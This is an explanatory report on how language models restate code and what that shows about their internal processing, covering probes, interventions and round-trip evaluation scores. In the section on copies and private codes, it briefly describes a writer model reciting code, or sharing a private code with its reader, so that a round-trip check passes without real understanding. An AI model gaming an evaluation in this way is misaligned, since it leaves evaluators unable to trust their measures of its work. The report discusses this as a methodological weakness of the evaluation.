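# What language models' own restatements of code show about how they read syntax, library calls and arithmetic

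## Code, restatements and hidden states

Large language models learn to predict how a text continues by training on large amounts of text, including source code. Current models routinely write, repair and explain programs. Given a line of Python, a model can also produce an English comment, a table, a tree, a formula, or pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps in a loose mixture of English and programming notation. A *restatement* is any text a model writes to express the meaning of given code in another form.

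Programmers want restatements of code mostly for documentation. In *Generating Equivalent Representations of Code by a Self-Reflection Approach*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) also used them as evidence about the model that wrote them. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they considered the best available for code, restate 500 short Python snippets. They argued that the way a model represents code reflects how it comprehends that code. By this reasoning, a model that writes out something like a grammatical tree would have grasped the grammar. The approach is appealing because anyone can read a model's text, whereas measuring what goes on inside a model takes access to its internals and a lot of work. But a restatement describes a program, so treating it as a description of the model needs an argument.

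### One line of Python, restated four ways

One of the statements that Li and colleagues gave to GPT-4o is short enough to serve as an example throughout:

```
sum(sum(i) if isinstance(i, list) else i for i in L)
```

Python adds up the elements of a list called L. If an element is itself a list, Python uses the sum of that inner list. For L = [1, [2, 3], 4], it adds 1, 5 and 4 to get 10.

A comment on this line might read "adds up a nested list". In pseudocode it becomes:

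```
total ← 0
for each element i of L:
    if i is a list:   increase total by the sum of i's members
    otherwise:        increase total by i
result: total
```

A table takes the line apart instead of walking through it:

| Code | Operation | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| `for i in L` | take the elements of L in turn | one value of i at a time |
| `isinstance(i, list)` | test whether i is a list | true or false |
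| `sum(i)` | add up i, if the test came out true | one number |
| `i` | keep i, if the test came out false | one number |
| outer `sum(...)` | add up all these numbers | the final value |

And an arithmetic expression compresses it again:

```
Σ v(i) over all i in L,   where  v(i) = Σ j over all j in i,  if i is a list
                                 v(i) = i,                    otherwise
```

The comment is the most natural of the four, but it is wrong because the original code goes only one level deep. For the nested list `L = [[1, [2]]]`, Python calls `sum` on the only element, `[1, [2]]`. The function starts from 0 and adds 1, then stops with an error because Python cannot add the list `[2]` to a number. A reader who had only the comment would expect 3, and a programmer rebuilding the code from it might well write a function that returns 3. "Adds up L, counting any inner list as the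 sum of its members" would be accurate, though few people would write it.

### Three meanings of "intermediate representation"

Papers on this subject often speak of intermediate representations, and they mean quite different things by it.

In compiler engineering, an intermediate representation is the internal language into which a compiler translates source code before producing machine instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models of GPT-4's generation could read the one used by LLVM, a widely adopted compiler framework. They describe it as low-level, typed and common to many programming languages. Their study covers how models read this kind of code and doesn't examine what models write of their own accord.

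Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal mechanisms, use the phrase for the numbers a model computes between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses it this way. The plainer name for these numbers is *hidden states*.

The third item is the text that models write about code, which Li and colleagues call "equivalent representations". They add to the confusion by suggesting that some of these texts, such as tables, could serve as an "intermediate language" between a requirement in English and the finished program. This report is about these restatements. It covers hidden states because restatements supposedly reveal them, and compilers mainly for their vocabulary.

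### What a parser builds and what a model receives

Before Python runs a line, a parser cuts it into grammatical units: identifiers, which are names such as `i` and `L`; keywords such as `for` and `if`; operators such as `+`; and literals, such as the number 1. From these units the parser builds a *syntax tree*, which records what sits inside what. For the example the tree looks roughly like this:

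```
call to sum
└─ generator
   ├─ value: if/else
   │   ├─ test:      call to isinstance, with i and list
   │   ├─ if true:   call to sum, with i
   │   └─ if false:  i
   └─ loop: i takes each value in L
```

The syntax tree does not show the order in which the code runs. The loop is written at the end of the line but starts first, and `sum(i)` is written before its test but runs after it. This order, including branches and repetitions, is called *control flow*. Compiler engineers draw it as a graph whose nodes are sequences of instructions without a branch and whose edges are the possible transitions between them.

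The programmer chose some of the names in the line, such as `L`, and renaming `L` to `prices` throughout would not change the value Python returns. But `sum` and `isinstance` belong to an *API*, the set of functions and methods that a language or library offers to other programs, each with defined behaviour. `sum` is defined to start from 0 and apply `+`, which nobody could learn from the name alone. The failure on ] follows from that definition.

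A language model is not given the grammatical structure of the code it reads. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, fragments of text that a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts according to how often character sequences occur, without regard to grammar. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which one tokenizer divides into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the dot changes nothing for the compiler, but the tokenizer then produces a dot and a whole word, and in the paper's example the model's translation of the program went from wrong to right. Li, Deng and Nie made such harmless changes to spacing and capitalisation across nine models and counted how often a correct output became incorrect or the reverse. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, this happened in 6.09 per cent of the cases where the input had changed, and in as many as 60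 per cent under one rewriting rule. So if a model has something like a syntax tree, it must have reconstructed it from tokens that often don't match the units of the grammar.

Any reconstruction takes place in the model's *layers*. A model turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and each layer revises the vector at every position, partly by bringing in information from other positions. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector at that stage. In most current models, information moves only from left to right, so the hidden state at `sum(i)` cannot reflect `for i in L`, which comes later in the example. If the model works out where `i` gets its values, the result has to appear at a later position. What the hidden states contain also seems to depend on the layer. In the two code models that *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) examined, early layers carried a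 good deal of surface syntax, middle layers carried something closer to the program's logic whatever the programming language, and late layers carried syntax again as the model prepared its output.

### Probes

The numbers in a hidden state are unlabeled, so researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recover some property of the code from them. They run many programs through the model and save the hidden states at a chosen layer and position. A parser or type checker supplies the property for each program, such as the type of a variable. Researchers fit the probe on some of these pairs of hidden states and properties, then test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning that they only take weighted sums of the numbers, so they can compute little on their own.

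In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) used programs containing a call with the function's name missing and two candidate functions that accept different types. They trained a probe to identify the argument's type at the gap from eight possibilities. To account for what a probe could achieve by fitting alone, they subtracted the accuracy of an identical probe trained on random labels. The maximum possible difference is 87.5 points, and probes trained and tested on the same kind of code scored between 84 and 87. Scores fell by 9 to 23 points when variables had misleading names, such as `var_float` for an integer. The hidden states therefore carried substantial type information, but variable names influenced it.

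A probe may score well because the hidden states already contain the information it is looking for, or because the probe has learned to compute that information itself. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. They found that probes could recover the robot's position and direction midway through a program, which the training text never showed. A linear probe reached 63.2 per cent, and a small two-layer network reached 82.3 per cent. However, the hidden states might have held only a record of the commands, which the probes had learned to execute. To test this, Jin and Rinard assigned the commands different meanings and trained new probes to recover the robot's state under those meanings. If the hidden states held only a record of the commands, the new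 probes should have done equally well. They did worse, which suggests that the hidden states already reflected the commands' real meanings.

A probe cannot establish that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one task, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9 per cent of the trials that a model had answered wrongly, so the information was present in those trials but did not affect the answer.

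### Interventions

Researchers test whether a hidden state matters by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes. The most common *intervention* replaces the state with one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, which it completes with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", the saved state contained information that made the two answers differ, and if the answer doesn't change, that information was at another layer or position.

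Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, applied the method to programs of 17 lines. A program might contain `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, scattered among irrelevant assignments, and end by asking for `z`. They trained a model from scratch, and it answered over 99.9 per cent of such questions correctly. They then ran a second version of each program, with the 8 replaced by another digit, and transplanted hidden states from it one at a time. The transplants that changed the answer showed the value moving along the chain of assignments, line by line, through successive layers. On many programs whose answer was in the first line, however, the value jumped straight to the end in the first layer. Early in training the model had learned to guess the number in the first line, which was often right, and it kept this shortcut after learning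 the general method, so its near-perfect score came from two different computations.

Researchers can also add a vector to a hidden state. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, found a program in which renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict a made-up type, `Repository`, instead of the correct `dict`. They averaged the difference between hidden states before and after such edits, then added that average to the model's hidden states on new programs. For edits that renamed types in Python code, this corrected 90 per cent of the smaller model's errors. Apparently the model could still infer the type, but the unfamiliar name had diverted it from the task.

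Interventions mislead too, chiefly because damaging a model also changes its output. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied the roles that variables play, such as accumulating a sum, as `total` does in the pseudocode above. Probes identified these roles well, and giving the variable a neutral name lowered their scores by less than two points. The researchers then removed directions associated with the roles from the hidden states of three models as these wrote programs. The role disappeared in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those programs passed their tests, and removing random directions did about as well by that measure. The 244 cases therefore don't show that the removed directions specifically control the roles.

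Probe and intervention results can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in the image models it studied, a probe could accurately recover a count from some late states even though swapping those states had no effect. Swapping some middle-layer states did change the answer, although a probe could recover little from them.

### The inference, divided into three questions

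Li and colleagues support their inference by remarking that language is the tool of thinking. They then repeatedly infer understanding from form. They take a plausible tree as evidence that the model grasps syntax, a good paraphrase of a function as evidence that it reasons about what the function does, and a formula as evidence that it uses mathematical knowledge. They acknowledge that it is unclear how a model would learn grammatical structure. In each of these inferences, they conflate three questions that need different evidence.

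Whether a restatement preserves a program's meaning depends only on the two texts, so it can be checked on any given input without looking inside the model. The restatement "adds up a nested list" fails on at least one input, regardless of what happened inside the model that wrote it. Scoring hundreds of restatements automatically is harder than it looks.

A correct restatement makes it likely that the model holds the information internally, but doesn't guarantee it in detail, because the model may have seen the same idiom explained in its training text. This is possible for the 500 snippets, which came from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Probes give better evidence. A model can also hold information to different degrees, as Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Brewing into Resolution*, using short Python programs whose answer is a single digit.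 They compared the layer at which a probe could first recover the answer with the layer from which the model's own remaining layers could produce it after the hidden state was moved into a prompt without the code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the second point came 10.7 layers later on average, more than a third of the model's depth. Between the two points, the hidden state contains the answer in a form the rest of the model cannot yet turn into output.

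A model's pseudocode can describe a program perfectly even if the model computes the answer another way. Suppose a model gives the value of the example for L = [1, [2, 3], 4] as 10, and its pseudocode keeps a running total, which would go 1, 6, 10. The model might instead collect the four numbers and add them all at the end, or recognise a familiar pattern. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets out the general idea, which is to treat the parts of a computation as variables, set one of them to a value it takes on another real input, and compare the outcome with the result expected under the proposed account. Here the other input could be [2, [2, 3], 4], for which the running total after the inner list is 7. A researcher would take the hidden state at the end of the inner list from that run and put it into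 the original one. The answer should change to 11 if the model keeps a running total there, and stay at 10 if it keeps each number at its own position and adds them only at the end.

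## How a restatement is produced and scored

Li and colleagues used a *round trip* to check automatically whether a restatement preserves the original code's meaning. One call to a model turns the code into a restatement, another call turns the restatement back into code, and a program compares the result with the original. If the two match, the restatement presumably contained everything that matters.

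### The loop

GPT-4o plays both parts. The *writer* receives a snippet and has to turn it into a new representation with the same meaning, from which the original Python can be reconstructed. So the writer's prompt already contains the criterion of the test. The *reader*, a separate call, receives the restatement without the snippet and has to write a Python statement from it. One trial runs as follows:

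1. The writer produces a restatement from the snippet and a memory of earlier trials, which is empty at the start.
2. The reader rebuilds the code.
3. A program compares the rebuilt code with the snippet and computes a similarity score between 0 and 1. Another call to GPT-4o rates the form of the restatement, also between 0 and 1.
4. The program inserts both scores into a fixed feedback text and adds the restatement and the feedback to the memory.

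The loop ends when both scores reach a threshold or the number of trials reaches a limit. Li and colleagues don't give a value for either. The procedure then returns the restatement with the highest sum of the two scores, which may not be the last one. The model's weights don't change, so only the longer prompt can carry information from one trial to the next.

The feedback gives it little to learn from. It repeats the two criteria, reports the two numbers and asks for better ones. It leaves out the rebuilt code, so the writer has no way of seeing which part the reader got wrong. (It also claims that people scored the restatement manually, which isn't true.)

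When a model can restate code in any form, it can most easily get a perfect similarity score by copying the snippet unchanged. To prevent this, Li and colleagues have GPT-4o rate how "non-code" the restatement is, with higher scores for texts further from the source code. However, this prompt contains only the restatement, so GPT-4o can judge whether the text looks like code but cannot detect that it repeats most of the snippet with different brackets.

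The writer's first pseudocode for the nested-sum line put an outer `SUM` around a loop whose branches yield `SUM(i)` or `i`. The final version instead starts a running total at 0, adds to it in each branch and returns it. Li and colleagues present this change as refinement by added detail, and they suspect that hallucination generally causes the low scores of first trials. In this case, the first version was already correct, and it was closer to the original line, which has no running total. The refinement loop seems to have improved the format, since in this experiment GPT-4o was rating how well-formed the pseudocode was. The running total appeared only after a request for a better score, so it may not show how GPT-4o comprehends the line.

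### The similarity score

The similarity score is the average of a text score and a syntax score. The text score comes from BLEU, a measure that researchers in machine translation devised for comparing a translation with a reference. It counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Tokens here are names, operators, brackets and numbers. Writing c for the original code and r for the rebuilt code:

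```
p(n)         = n-grams of r that also occur in c  /  all n-grams of r
text(c, r)   = [ p(1) · p(2) · p(3) · p(4) ]^(1/4)

syntax(c, r) = subtrees of r that also occur in c  /  all subtrees of r

score(c, r)  = 0.5 · text(c, r) + 0.5 · syntax(c, r)
```

The text score is a geometric mean, so it is zero if any of the four fractions is zero. Li and colleagues describe the equal weights as an empirical choice.

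The snippet `[x for x in d if x > 0]` collects the positive values in `d`. A reader might restate it as `[x for x in d if x >= 0]`, which also keeps zeros, or as `list(filter(lambda x: x > 0, d))`, which does the same thing as the original using a different construction.

| Rebuilt code | Single tokens | Pairs | Triples | Fours | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with `>=` | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 5/8 | 0.74 |
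| with `filter` | 5/14 | 2/13 | 1/12 | 0/11 | 0 |

For d = [−1, 0, 2], the original and the `filter` version both return [2], while the `>=` version returns [0, 2]. The `>=` version still scores 0.74, while the correct `filter` version scores 0. The longest run of tokens the `filter` version shares with the original is `x > 0`, which has only three tokens, so no group of four matches. Even with a perfect syntax score, the `filter` version could not score above 0.5 overall.

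A single error lowers the score less in a longer line. The nested-sum line, `sum(sum(i) if isinstance(i, list) else i for i in L)`, has 20 tokens. If the reader writes `tuple` instead of `list`, the text score is 0.86. By Li and colleagues' description, the syntax score ignores the text surface, so replacing one name with another leaves it at 1. The total is 0.93, although the restated line raises an error on `[1, [2, 3], 4]`. The text score formula, as printed, also lacks BLEU's penalty for output that is too short. A reader that returned only `sum(i)` would therefore get a text score of 1, because every n-gram in that fragment occurs in the original.

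*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) gives similar examples, using a measure of surface similarity that, much like this score, averages a text comparison and a tree comparison. Flipping one operator in a function that tests for palindromes made every output wrong but left a surface similarity of 0.99. An equivalent function in a different style had a surface similarity of 0.48.

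In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) checked such scores on a round trip. A language model translated machine code into LLVM's intermediate representation, and a compiler turned the result back into machine code. Each test program computed a checksum of its intermediate values, so running it exposed a faulty translation. Of the unoptimised programs that compiled, 338 were correct and 228 were not, and the average BLEU score with n-grams up to four was 0.77 in both groups. Programs scoring above 0.9 often failed. CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares syntax trees and data flow, did best on optimised programs, but its correlation with correctness was only 0.35.

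Similarity scores can be useful for ranking models. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, found that models with higher CodeBLEU scores generally also wrote more working programs. The score's errors on single programs can average out over a whole benchmark, but Li and colleagues draw their conclusions from individual restatements, so they can't rely on this averaging.

They also used the score to choose which restatements to study, keeping only those that scored above 0.9 both for similarity and for being non-code. This favours texts that keep the names, the constants and their order. "Collect the positive values in d" is a good restatement of the short example, but whether it is kept depends on whether the reader happens to write a comprehension or a `filter`. Plain comments made up less than 1 per cent of the forms Li and colleagues found, perhaps partly because of this cutoff.

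### Running the rebuilt program

The obvious remedy is to run both programs and compare what they do. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, did this a few months before Li and colleagues published. Their interest was in measuring models rather than restatements. The round-trip correctness of a piece of code x is the expected value of a comparison, taken over the descriptions y that the writer might produce and the programs x̂ that the reader might build from each:

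```
RTC(x) = E over y from writer(x) [ E over x̂ from reader(y) [ sim(x̂, x) ] ]
```

In the main experiments, sim is 1 if the rebuilt code passes all the unit tests written for the original, and 0 otherwise. The average was estimated from three descriptions of each piece of code, with one rebuilt version per description. The reader was given the surrounding code, with a description of at most 128 characters in place of the missing part.

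This arrangement has a weakness, because the surrounding code may be enough to fill the gap. Allamanis and colleagues therefore replaced the description with an empty instruction ("TODO: Implement.") and subtracted the score that the reader achieved with that. They call the difference the *lift*. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, they obtained these percentages among others:

| Model | Solved from a human description | Round-trip correctness | Lift |
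|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 30.4 |

PaLM 2-S rebuilt 8.5 per cent of the functions without any description and 8.3 per cent with its own, so its descriptions did not help. The 8.3 per cent alone would have looked like evidence of comprehension, which is why it is useful to calculate the lift, the second rate minus the first. Across seven models, round-trip correctness correlated at 0.96 with the ordinary measure of coding ability. These models are long out of date, but the lift is still a good idea, and Li and colleagues have no equivalent measure. They could have given the reader model only the constants and names from each snippet and measured how often it still rebuilt the code.

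Allamanis and colleagues also collected 5,961 stretches of code from 58 open-source projects, excluding any whose deletion made no difference to the tests. One of these, from a function that reports items not seen recently, shows the advantage of scoring by running the code. Gemini 1 Pro described it three times. One description left out the condition that the window of recent items must be full, and another was invented. The third was accurate but a little ambiguous about "discarding" the oldest item. The reader took this to mean removing the item, whereas the original code only read it. The rebuilt code still passed the tests because the original data structure automatically drops its oldest item soon afterwards, but the difference would have lowered its score on an n-gram count.

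Unit tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), which scores English summaries of Python functions, generates inputs automatically with a *fuzzer*, runs both programs on each and uses the share of inputs with identical outputs as the score. Dristi and Dwyer validated the score by judging pairs of summaries themselves. On the 84 pairs where both agreed which summary was more correct, that summary also scored higher in 96 per cent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 rated correctness from the code and the summary alone, the figures were 51 and 60 per cent, with ties counted as misses. This suggests that even strong recent models are poor at spotting errors in a restatement by reading it. Stricter comparisons are possible for some languages. *Chain-of-Descriptions* (2025) converted hardware designs to English summaries and back, then compared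 the two designs with a formal equivalence checker instead of a set of test inputs.

### Copies, private codes and repairs

Even with a perfect comparison, a successful round trip would show that the reader could rebuild the program's behaviour, but not how much of that behaviour the restatement expressed.

Allamanis and colleagues note that the writer could ignore its instruction and recite the code, which the reader could then copy back for a perfect score. They consider this unlikely in ordinary models, though it could well arise in a model trained to maximise the score. Li and colleagues do no training, but they repeatedly ask for a higher score and set no limit on length. Partial copying is common. Dristi and Dwyer found that summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash often go through the implementation step by step and reuse words from the source. These summaries were among the most correct, at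 0.88 out of 1. To measure how much a summary constrains the implementation, they had three models each rebuild the function three times, and computed how much the nine versions differed in structure and vocabulary. The versions should differ more when the summary says what the function achieves than when it is a thinly disguised copy. Summaries by most modern models scored between 0.25 and 0.5 on this scale, where 1 means maximum diversity.

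The writer can also use a private code. One of the snippets calls pandas, a library for handling data:

```
pd.date_range('2016-01-01', freq='WOM-2FRI', periods=13)
```

GPT-4o restated it as:

```
<<<DR<<'2016-01-01', 'WOM-2FRI', 13>>>>
```

Li and colleagues list this among the restatements they analysed and remark that such forms are hard to understand. All three arguments are copied from the snippet, and `DR` abbreviates the function's name. `WOM-2FRI` is pandas notation for the second Friday of the month, so the call produces 13 dates, starting with 8 January 2016. The restatement does not explain this. A reader can rebuild the call by recognising a familiar pattern of arguments, without working out any dates, and the writer may not have worked them out either. "The second Friday of each month, 13 times, from January 2016" would be much better evidence that the writer understood the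 call, because those words do not appear in the code.

The words in such a code may even be wrong. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which uses round trips to filter training data for hardware design, gives the example of a writer that calls every multiplier an adder and every adder a multiplier, and a reader that makes the same swap. The errors cancel and the round trip succeeds. A different reader would expose the swap, which is a reason to doubt round trips in which one model does both jobs. Dristi and Dwyer replaced their usual reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two models from other developers, and the correctness scores stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.88. Their scores therefore probably don't depend on a code private to one model. But models trained on the same public code still share its conventions, and might all interpret `DR` correctly.

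The round trip can also repair errors. In *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 describe faulty Java functions in English, then write each function again from its description and its signature (the line with its name and parameters), without telling it about any bugs. For 100 of 164 faulty functions, at least one rebuilt version passed all the tests, and the researchers checked these repairs by hand and judged 97 correct. They explain this as regression toward the mean, because bugs are rare in training text and a model that writes what is most probable tends to write code without them. Older translation models that went through another programming language instead of English repaired at most 5 of the 164 on average. These models were much smaller, which accounts for some of the gap,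 but the researchers also suspect that a literal translation preserves the bug.

The repair may happen when the writer describes what the function was evidently supposed to do, or when the reader produces the usual code for that name regardless of the description. In both cases the restatement has failed to determine the program that comes back. When the original code is correct, the same tendency hides bad restatements. Given the faulty comment "adds up a nested list", a reader that has often seen the nested-sum idiom might still write exactly the right code. Dristi and Dwyer acknowledge that the reader's pretrained knowledge may affect their scores. Their reader also gets the function's signature, and a name such as `is_palindrome` leaves little for the summary to add. Subtracting the score for an empty description would show how much the summary adds.

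### Round trips on data

Another kind of round trip uses no description. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) introduces RoundTripCodeEval (RTCE), a benchmark in which a model has to work out by itself what a compression program does to a given text. The simplest of the four algorithms is run-length encoding, which turns "aaabbbcc" into "a3b3c2". Each of 250 texts appears in four tasks, in which the model receives either the encoder or the decoder and has to work out either the compressed or the original text. Two of the tasks require it to reason backwards, for instance from "a3b3c2" to the original text with only the encoder. Lossless compression has exactly one right answer in each direction, so the benchmark needs no similarity score, and a vague but plausible answer fails.

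The 15 models were open ones with up to 33 billion parameters. The best, QwQ-32B, had five attempts at each task and got at least one right in these percentages of cases:

| Algorithm | Encode, given the encoder | Encode, given the decoder | Decode, given the decoder | Decode, given the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Lempel–Ziv–Welch | 18.0 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
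| Arithmetic coding | 27.6 | 41.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Huffman | 0 | 0 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

Huffman's algorithm counts the symbols, builds a tree from the counts and reads off a code of varying length for each symbol. No model encoded any text correctly when given the encoder, and only one did when given the decoder, for one text. Models occasionally decoded texts correctly.

Maveli and colleagues' results show that a model which could surely describe run-length encoding in a sentence may be unable to carry it out reliably, so a good description is weak evidence of an ability to execute. The results don't justify their broader conclusion that models lack the internal coherence needed to reason about code in both directions. The researchers observed only outputs, and a long calculation can fail through one bookkeeping slip even if the model has the algorithm right. Scores fell sharply as the text got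 longer, as one would expect if slips accumulate. The prompts also asked for the answer without any explanation, which is a handicap in a task with dozens of steps. And the models tested are well behind the best of late 2026.

Training on worked examples helped unevenly. Maveli and colleagues recorded the steps of correct runs, had another model describe them in words, and trained QwQ-32B on those descriptions. At the lower of two sampling temperatures, its success rate at encoding with the encoder rose to 80 per cent for run-length coding and 79 per cent for arithmetic coding. Decoding arithmetic codes reached only 31 per cent, and Huffman encoding stayed at zero. The exact figure for arithmetic decoding, 30.77 per cent, equals 4 out of 13, which suggests the test sets were tiny, so only the large differences mean much.

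In a test of self-correction, QwQ-32B criticised its own answer, decided whether to keep it and rewrote it if necessary, for up to two rounds. On arithmetic coding, the first round measurably improved the results, especially on tasks that require reasoning backwards, and the second added little. Revision fixed formatting and superficial slips, but not errors in tracking the state of the calculation or in inverting the program. The gains were limited even though the loop stopped as soon as an answer was correct, which prevented later revisions from spoiling it. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models repaired programs they had written. The first round helped most, and two rounds achieved 76 to 95 per cent of the total improvement. Models repaired about 77 per cent of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45 per cent of failed assertions, where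 the program runs but a check on its results fails.

Li and colleagues claim that their loop substantially reduces hallucination. Their evidence is that final restatements score higher than first ones on a measure that counts shared n-grams and subtrees, and on GPT-4o's rating of the form. A writer can raise both scores by copying more of the snippet and tidying the layout, the kinds of change that self-correction seems to handle best. Testing whether the restatements also became more accurate would require running the code that the reader rebuilt from the first and last versions of each.

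## Which forms a model chooses when free to choose

Most of what Li and colleagues claim about comprehension comes from an experiment in which GPT-4o could restate code in any form, as long as the result was not code. The 500 snippets, most of them a single line, came from a dataset called CoNaLa. Li and colleagues took the restatements that passed the 0.9 cutoff on both scores and sorted them by hand:

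| Form | Share (%) | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 33.48 | named entries in curly brackets, such as `"operand_1": 1000` |
| Paraphrased API calls | 30.62 | the original nesting of calls, with descriptive function names |
| Flowchart | 10.26 | labelled boxes joined by arrows |
| Table | 7.9 | one column for each part of the code |
| Pseudocode | 4.5 | inputs, then numbered steps |
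| XML | 3.4 | parts of the code between nested tags |
| SQL-like | 2.7 | a query resembling SQL, the usual database language |
| Arithmetic expression | 2.2 | mathematical symbols |
| Comment | 0.87 | an English sentence |
| Other | 3.2 | unusual symbols and private abbreviations |

Li and colleagues don't say how many of the 500 restatements passed the filter. The percentages can't be shares of all 500, because 33.48 per cent of 500 is 167.4, and no smaller total produces all ten percentages either. They also add up to only 99.13. Even if all 500 restatements had passed, there would have been only about 11 arithmetic expressions and four comments.

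The boundaries between the groups are also unclear. One of the "flowcharts" restates a line that removes the commas from a string and converts it to a number. It has no branches and reads `[Assign] <- [Variable "my_float"] <- [Cast "float"]`, followed by the rest of the expression in brackets. Someone else might have classified it as a paraphrased API call. Li and colleagues don't report how many people sorted the restatements or how often they agreed.

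### The case for a preference

Li and colleagues class dictionaries, flowcharts, tables and XML as structured forms, which together make up 55.04 per cent. They infer that language models treat code as a structured sequence rather than plain text. They were surprised that comments were rare, since so much of a model's training text is ordinary language.

They also argue that the form follows the content. Code that searches a list tends to become a query, and code full of calculations tends to become a formula, which they take as a sign that the model adopts different ways of thinking. Their example of a search is a line that goes through a list and collects the position `i` of every entry `j` that contains either of two words, `how` or `what`, after converting the entry to lower case. GPT-4o restated it as:

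```
EXTRACT i FROM ENUMERATE myList WHEN j CONVERT_TO_LOWER CONTAINS how OR what
```

The query form suits this line well, but other examples in the same study don't fit the pattern. A line that multiplies random numbers by 1000 and cuts off the decimals became a dictionary, and one that adds a hundred years to a timestamp became XML. To support the claim, Li and colleagues would need to sort the snippets by content and count the forms within each kind, which they don't do. Even that count would be rough, because there are at most about a dozen queries and a dozen formulas.

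### How the design disfavours comments

A comment can be perfectly accurate and still fail the filter. One of the few that passed restates this line, which takes two values from each element of a list:

```
[(x['x'], x['y']) for x in d]

Extract pair (x['x'], x['y']) from all elements in list d
```

Half of this comment is copied code. A more natural comment would be "collect the x and y values of every element of d". From that, a reader might write `[(e['x'], e['y']) for e in d]`, which differs only in the name of the loop variable. But the new name appears three times and breaks up most of the n-grams, so the text score falls to 0.46. Even with a perfect syntax score, the total is only 0.73, far below 0.9. A reader can see from the copied expression that the variable is called `x`, which may be the only reason this comment is in the sample.

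The non-code score alone should favour plain English. Satisfying both scores is harder, because a comment that quotes enough code for the original to be rebuilt token by token starts to look like code. A dictionary avoids this by storing every name and constant under a new label. Paraphrased API calls work in much the same way, keeping the arguments and nesting but changing the function names. These two groups make up 64 per cent of the sample.

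The filter's effect on the shares is simple to write down. Let w(f) be the proportion of all restatements that end up in form f, and p(f) the probability that a restatement in that form passes:

```
share(f) = w(f) · p(f)  /  Σ w(g) · p(g) over all forms g
```

Suppose GPT-4o wrote 250 comments and 250 dictionaries, and 2 of the comments and 230 of the dictionaries passed. Comments would then make up 0.9 per cent of the sample, about what Li and colleagues found, even though the model chose them half the time. The published results don't rule out these invented numbers. The loop also affects w(f), because the writer is asked for higher scores in each round of feedback and can change form between trials.

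The wording of the request probably matters too. The prompt asks for "a new representation" from which the Python can be reconstructed, and hardly anyone would ask for a comment that way. The nearest precedent for letting a model choose its own format is *Beyond Natural Language* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which studied reasoning problems instead of code. When the researchers added an instruction encouraging GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro to use formats other than ordinary language, the models wrote lists, logical expressions and tables, in proportions that varied with the task. The researchers report that the models did not explore such formats without the instruction. If the same holds for code, GPT-4o writes prose by default, and the request led it to use other forms.

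### What round trips do to descriptions

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) used a round trip to improve a prompt for describing code, which considerably changed what the descriptions contained. A Gemini model described Python files in English and rebuilt them from the descriptions. The score was the share of the original tests that the rebuilt files passed, minus a small penalty for length. Another Gemini model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, and a program kept each version that raised the score. The first prompt asked for behaviour, not a line-by-line transcription. The final prompt requires all imports, the exact names and literal values of constants, and complete function signatures, and it forbids conceptual overviews and design rationale. On two files not used in the optimisation, it raised the average share of tests passed from 0.5 to 1.0.

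Two files are a very small sample, but the change in the prompt is informative. It excludes the kind of sentence that programmers write as a comment, so this doesn't show that Gemini prefers lists of imports to overviews. An n-gram score is stricter than tests and would probably push further in the same direction.

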